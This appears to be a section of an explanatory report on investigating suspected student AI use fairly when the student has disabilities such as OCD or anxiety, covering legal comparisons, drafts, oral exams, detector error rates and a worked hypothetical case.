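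Her account of the procedure is also closer to Newby's. He gave Adelphi evidence that its officer ignored, and Doe says she gave OSAA proof that she hadn't used AI. The resemblance would be strong if OSAA never considered that proof, but much weaker if its decision letter explains why the proof was unconvincing. Michigan sends appeals to a separate committee, which is better in principle than Adelphi's arrangement, but Doe says her appeal hasn't progressed.

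Both accusers also wrote something that helped the student. The Adelphi professor's email was about Newby's essay, and the judge treated it as undermining the charge. Doe's instructor wrote a post worrying about seeing AI everywhere, but the quoted passage doesn't mention Doe's essays, so it is much less useful to her.

Doe's clearest similarity to the students who lost is the legal route. Newby only had to show that Adelphi broke its own rules or acted irrationally, but a federal judge can't review Doe's case the same way. A university doesn't automatically violate the Constitution when it breaks its own rules, and under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984) federal courts can't order state officials to obey state law, which would probably include a state university's own procedures. Doe has to prove disability discrimination or a constitutional violation, which Yang tried to prove with his due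 process claims.

Because Doe attends a public university, she has constitutional rights against it that Newby and Rignol don't have against their private ones. But how much protection those rights require depends on how severe the penalty is. Yang faced expulsion and got an advocate, a panel and the chance to question witnesses. A court may decide that Doe's lighter penalty required much less.

Federal judges have also been unwilling to step in early. Yang, Rignol and the Hingham family all failed to get a preliminary injunction, and so did Doe, according to GradPilot.

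The losses in Minnesota and at Yale are of little help to a judge deciding Doe's claim that OSAA refused to adapt its process to her disabilities, because neither Yang nor Rignol seems to have made such a claim. Judge Marber didn't need to consider one.

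## How can a university investigate suspected AI use fairly when the student is disabled?

A university can treat a disabled student fairly and still try to catch AI use. It needs more than one kind of evidence, and it has to adapt how the student answers questions without making the answers easy to fake. But a student with severe anxiety often struggles most with the checks that are hardest to cheat, such as a live conversation about the essay.

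Universities have good reason to check for AI use. *Making AI work for students* (2026) reports that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without the knowledge the work should demonstrate. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, and Advance HE, a charity that advises universities on teaching, based the report on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. Students are often unsure what the rules allow, and a university usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed them.

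The research describes people's experience and does not measure how much cheating goes on. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) gives the sample as 244 staff and 91 students, so it leans towards the staff's view. HEPI (2026), a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates, and 94% said they used generative AI to support assessed work. Much of that use may be within the rules. If nearly everyone uses AI for something, "What did you use AI for?" is a better question for an investigator to ask than "Did you use AI?"

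The most detailed advice on procedure comes from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. Its *Casework note* tells universities that they have to prove misconduct and that the student doesn't have to disprove it. It also asks them to consider whether their assumptions about AI could be biased against a disabled student's writing style. The OIA has no authority over Michigan, but an American university could follow nearly all of its advice.

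### Drafts and version history

A version history can show an essay growing over several days as the student wrote, cut and moved sentences. Goldbach, whose company sells software that documents the writing process, argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake this record. That is true, but Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that AI agents can fake it by writing and revising a document over time. A natural-looking history is still fairly good evidence in the student's favour, because a student would have to plan the fake before anyone became suspicious.

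A missing version history is much weaker evidence against the student. Bassett and colleagues think it is unfair to penalise students for lacking drafts unless the assignment asked for them. An essay that appears in a single paste needs an explanation, but the student may have written it in another program. The OIA advises universities to tell students what they think a file's metadata shows and let them respond.

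Students also can't rebut every accusation with drafts. One case summary in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a postgraduate whose essay contained apparently invented references. The student sent the university earlier versions and the sources they had really used, but the university still upheld the allegation.

A student with OCD may delete old drafts because they feel wrong, and software that records every keystroke could make the urge to check and rewrite worse. The university could accept other evidence of the student's work, such as handwritten notes or emails to a tutor, and let the student explain it in writing. This evidence should count for somewhat less than dated drafts saved on a server, because a student could produce handwritten notes after the accusation.

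### Comparison with supervised writing

Comparing the suspected essays with the student's supervised writing, as suggested earlier for Doe, could help in other cases too, but a student can make the comparison less reliable by giving a chatbot old essays to imitate.

Bassett and colleagues reject comparing a suspected essay with the student's other writing because suspicious staff will notice the differences and overlook the similarities. Rejecting the method seems too strong, since the university can reduce this bias by giving the samples to a reader who doesn't know which essay is under suspicion.

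In the published OIA case closest to Doe's, an autistic student with anxiety and depression said they couldn't attend a disciplinary panel and sent in details of their planning and notes instead. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, decided that AI had written parts of it and gave the essay a zero. The ombudsman upheld the student's complaint, partly because the panel hadn't shared all the work it used for comparison and hadn't properly considered the planning evidence. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. A rule against relying only on detector scores wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the panel had examined the essay itself.

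If a student writes a supervised sample without their usual accommodations, it will probably be rougher than the essay, and the difference would look like evidence of AI use. Allowing extra time and breaks doesn't weaken the check, because it works by keeping AI out of the room and depends little on time pressure.

### A conversation about the essay

British universities often hold a viva, or oral exam, when they doubt that a student wrote something, and this can settle a case quickly. In one OIA summary, a student told the examiners that AI had helped to write a dissertation, and the ombudsman rejected the student's later complaint. Investigators still need to ask exactly what the student is admitting to, since a frightened student may be confessing only to using a spelling checker.

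A viva can clear a student who studied an AI-written essay the night before, or fail an honest student who wrote the essay months ago and has forgotten parts of it. One international student appealed, arguing that the long delay before the viva had affected their recall. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university had relied on the viva alone, hadn't shared its evidence beforehand and hadn't asked how the student had worked on the assignment.

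Severe anxiety adds to these problems. Most guidance on adjusting vivas is for doctoral students, but much of it would work in a misconduct case. Royal Holloway's *Viva reasonable adjustments for PhD students* advises examiners to tell students the broad areas of questioning half an hour in advance, allow for rambling or trouble finding words, and provide breaks. The University of Bristol's *Alternative exam arrangements for disabled PGR students* mentions quiet rooms and mock oral exams. For misconduct meetings, Grewal (2024), a trainee solicitor, recommends breaks and a pace that suits the student.

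Some changes could make the test useless. In *Disability Adjustments and the Viva*, a page from the British postgraduate education body UKCGE, someone playing devil's advocate asks whether replacing a doctoral viva with a written exam would bring back the AI problem. It would if the student answered at home, where a chatbot could write the answers, but not if the student typed them in a supervised room on a computer without internet access.

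The table adds two formats to the earlier invented example, in which anxiety reduced the likelihood ratio of a poor explanation to 2.

| Format | AI wrote the essay, poor explanation | Student wrote it, poor explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary live questioning | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Topics half an hour ahead, with breaks | 50% | 12% | about 4 |
| Written answers from home | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |

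Giving out the topics early helps some cheats in this example, but it helps honest students more, so a poor explanation becomes twice as informative. Up to a point, accommodations may not involve the trade-off people often describe between fairness to the student and the strength of the test, because a test in which anxiety can be mistaken for ignorance is already weak. Beyond that point, accommodations do weaken the test. For example, giving a student the exact questions a week early would leave plenty of time to memorise a chatbot's answers.

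A support person can sit beside the student, ask for a break or point out that a question was unclear, but should do no more than that. If the support person is a tutor who knows the book, the university should make sure that the answers come from the student.

### A second reader and a different grader

Having a second person read the essay puts almost no strain on the student, so it is the easiest check to use when the student has OCD or anxiety. The second reader needs a good record of recognising AI writing and shouldn't know about the first accusation.

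Even a skilled reader's opinion isn't enough by itself. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from a vice provost at Washington State University, concludes that suspicion alone can't support a finding, because experts also flag some human writing by mistake. Bassett and colleagues go further and call even expert detection "ultimately meaningless", because a student could have written any text that an AI produces. But universities decide most cases on what is likely, and the possibility that a student wrote a text doesn't make it likely that they did.

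The main risk for a disabled student is that both readers mistake the same unusual style for AI writing. Mixing in some of the student's supervised writing, as in the test described earlier, helps reveal this error.

Fairness also depends on who decides the case. According to Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, the instructor who suspects a student gathers the evidence, tries to meet the student and then decides whether misconduct is more likely than not. A hearing board reviews the case if the student appeals, so a student who is too anxious to appeal may be judged only by the instructor who made the accusation.

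Giving resubmitted work to a different grader is one of the simplest changes a university can make, and it doesn't make any check easier to cheat. The new grader may know less about what the class covered, but a marking guide and a copy of the assignment should mostly solve that. A university could offer this to every accused student, so disabled students wouldn't have to prove they need it.

### A detector score

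A detector also requires nothing from the student during the investigation, but the student can't question it. Bassett and colleagues argue that a score can never show that AI use is more likely than not, because nobody knows what share of essays AI wrote. In their example, a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A flag is then right 97.5% of the time if 30% of papers are AI-written, but only 47.6% of the time if 1% are.

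The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With those error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong if AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers. Few universities could now be confident that the share is lower. The same uncertainty affects every other kind of evidence, including drafts and vivas.

There are better reasons to be cautious about detector scores. The low error rates described earlier are for Pangram and GPTZero, but many universities have used Turnitin's detector. An average error rate can also be wrong for a student with a very unusual style. And a score can't show whether a student used AI in a forbidden way or used software that the university itself recommended.

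In the opinion piece *Disability, assistive technology and integrity double standards* (2026), Oldham, the Open University's academic integrity co-lead, complains that British universities investigate students for using writing aids that their disability funding pays for. A Canadian working group notes in Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) that Turnitin acknowledges its detector will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. Students can't easily tell where Grammarly's grammar checking ends and those features begin.

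Wonkhe's *Now that’s what I call The Secret Life of Students 2026* (2026) describes Amara, a hypothetical student whose case the higher education news site presented to the ombudsman and the regulator. She has dyslexia and uses funded software that suggests ways to reword sentences. A detector gives her dissertation a score of 67%, and the university calls her to a viva four months later without showing her the report. Her disability and the delay could explain both the score and a poor viva, which the university might treat as separate pieces of evidence.

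A university can prevent some of this by stating in writing which software functions a student may use in each assignment. A detector score could still prompt a closer look, but the student should see the full report and be able to name any software that might explain the score.

### What are universities doing now?

Some universities have stopped using detectors, including Washington State, which cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Davis writes that a third of its hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's output. These findings show that the accusations were badly supported, but they don't establish that the students were innocent. Davis also estimates that a 1% error rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assignments that Turnitin analysed there in autumn 2024.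 The estimate is a little high because it assumes that every assignment was human-written, but even half as many would be a lot of students to accuse.

Mount Royal's working group lists other universities that have switched off or declined Turnitin's detector, including Vanderbilt, the Australian National University, Western University and the University of Waterloo. Waterloo cited its own tests, in which Turnitin rated human writing as 100% AI-generated. The group recommends that Mount Royal do the same. Much of the research it cites dates from 2023 and 2024, and the best detectors have improved since then. Its case against detectors is therefore weaker on general accuracy than on their trouble with disguised AI text and students' inability to check a score.

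Michigan State University's *Turnitin AI Detection* tells staff that the tool is "not currently available" and that detectors shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student. This is milder than Davis's description, which includes Michigan State among the universities that have "banned" Turnitin's AI detection in misconduct cases. The university's wording seems to leave room for using a score from another detector alongside other evidence.

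Other universities keep detectors but limit how staff can use them. UW-Whitewater (2026) tells instructors never to rely on a score alone and to treat scores below 20% as unreliable. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* allows scores only as a supplement to more reliable evidence. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), from a Boise State committee, recommends against using scores as evidence.

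A rule against relying on a detector score alone is sensible, but an instructor can follow it without having independent evidence. After seeing a high score, the instructor might reread the essay and count its formal tone as a second piece of evidence, even though the score may have caused that impression. The rule also might not have helped Doe, since nobody has reported that the university ran a detector on her essays. Washington State's position that suspicion isn't enough would cover more cases like hers.

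As universities move away from detectors, they may rely more on what students say about their work. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly depend on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. A student whose unusual style put them at risk of being flagged by a detector may now be at risk because they are anxious in an interview.

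#### Supervised writing

The other response is to supervise more of the work. The Office for Students reports that closed-book exams and presentations are becoming more common, and says secure assessment is often the most effective approach. Steptoe notes that American sales of "blue books", the paper booklets for handwritten exams, have risen sharply. A student who writes in a supervised room is much less likely to be accused of using AI, which could be a relief to someone with Doe's diagnoses.

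Many disabled students find take-home essays easier than exams. Take-home work lets a student with OCD rewrite a paragraph many times, or stop during a bad day. In an exam hall, the same student may spend half the time on the first page. Goldbach similarly argues that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably.

The regulator says assessment should be accessible as well as secure. That could mean extra time, a small room, or a locked-down computer that runs only the student's approved software. The university could also split a long essay into several supervised sessions. These arrangements require money and staff time, and they don't suit every subject. In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), an instructor who objected to losing the detector halfway through a semester pointed out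 that some courses can't easily replace writing assignments with in-person assessment.

Davis points instructors to the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates secure assessments from open ones. Students could write most essays at home and complete a few pieces under supervision. The supervised work would show what they can do unaided and give an investigator something to compare with a suspicious essay.

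### A worked case

Lena is a hypothetical student with OCD and generalized anxiety disorder. Her university has approved extra time, a quiet exam room and a spelling and grammar program for her. Her literature course bans AI-generated text. Her instructor thinks her essay on *Frankenstein* sounds like a chatbot wrote it, and can't find one of its quotations in the assigned edition.

The instructor first writes down which passages seem suspicious and why, before any detector score can influence the list. The university then checks what Lena's approved program does. The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) is a useful model because it classifies the function a student uses rather than the whole product. Lena's program can correct grammar, which is allowed, and rewrite paragraphs, which isn't. The instructor reports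 the essay to the integrity office and takes no further part in deciding the case.

Within a week, the office sends Lena a letter. In it, the office names the rule, marks the suspicious passages and includes all the evidence. It also tells her that her grade is on hold and asks what she needs in order to respond.

The student asks for written questions that she can answer at home. The disability office confirms that she struggles with rapid oral questioning, and the investigator doesn't ask for her medical history. Oldham quotes the ombudsman's principle that the effect of an impairment matters, rather than its cause. The integrity office refuses her request because a chatbot could write her answers at home, and it gives her that reason in writing. She accepts its offer to tell her the topics half an hour ahead and let her type her answers in a quiet supervised room, with breaks and an adviser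 beside her.

Lena sends her version history, which shows 11 days of small changes and one paste of 300 words. She says she moved the pasted text from a file of notes, and she sends that file too. The quotation turns out to be from the 1818 edition of *Frankenstein*, while the class was using Mary Shelley's revised 1831 edition.

Two weeks after the report, she answers questions about the essay. She explains her argument well but can't say why she chose one unusual word, and the investigator gives that little weight because most writers couldn't either. A second reader then gets the essay without her name, mixed with her exam answers, other students' work and some AI-written essays. The reader suspects the contested essay but also one of her exam answers.

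Suppose the investigator initially thought there was a 20% chance that AI wrote Lena's essay. A gradual writing history like hers might turn up for 60% of students who wrote their own essays and 10% of those who used AI. Based on the earlier table, 88% of honest students and 50% of those who used AI would explain the essay well in the format she used. If these two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that AI wrote her essay falls to about 2%. The second reader's opinion hardly changes that, because the reader also suspected AI use in her supervised writing. The office clears her, explains why, and releases the essay for another instructor to grade.

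The same procedure could also lead to a finding against her. Suppose the whole essay had appeared in a single paste, she had no notes, and she couldn't explain its main argument even with the adjustments. If a single paste appears in 50% of AI-written essays and 10% of others, the paste alone would raise the probability from 20% to about 56%. Her diagnoses wouldn't explain this evidence, and the office could reasonably find her responsible. It would still have to explain why it chose a particular penalty and why a lighter one wouldn't be enough.

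Lena could then appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. That person should be able to reconsider the evidence as well as the procedure, and the penalty should wait until the appeal is over. Appeals inside a university can succeed. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F for alleged AI use. The appeal should also allow for Lena's anxiety, for instance by letting her argue her case in writing. Writing from home is much less of a problem at this stage, because the appeal depends on whether her argument is right, regardless of whether she had help writing it.
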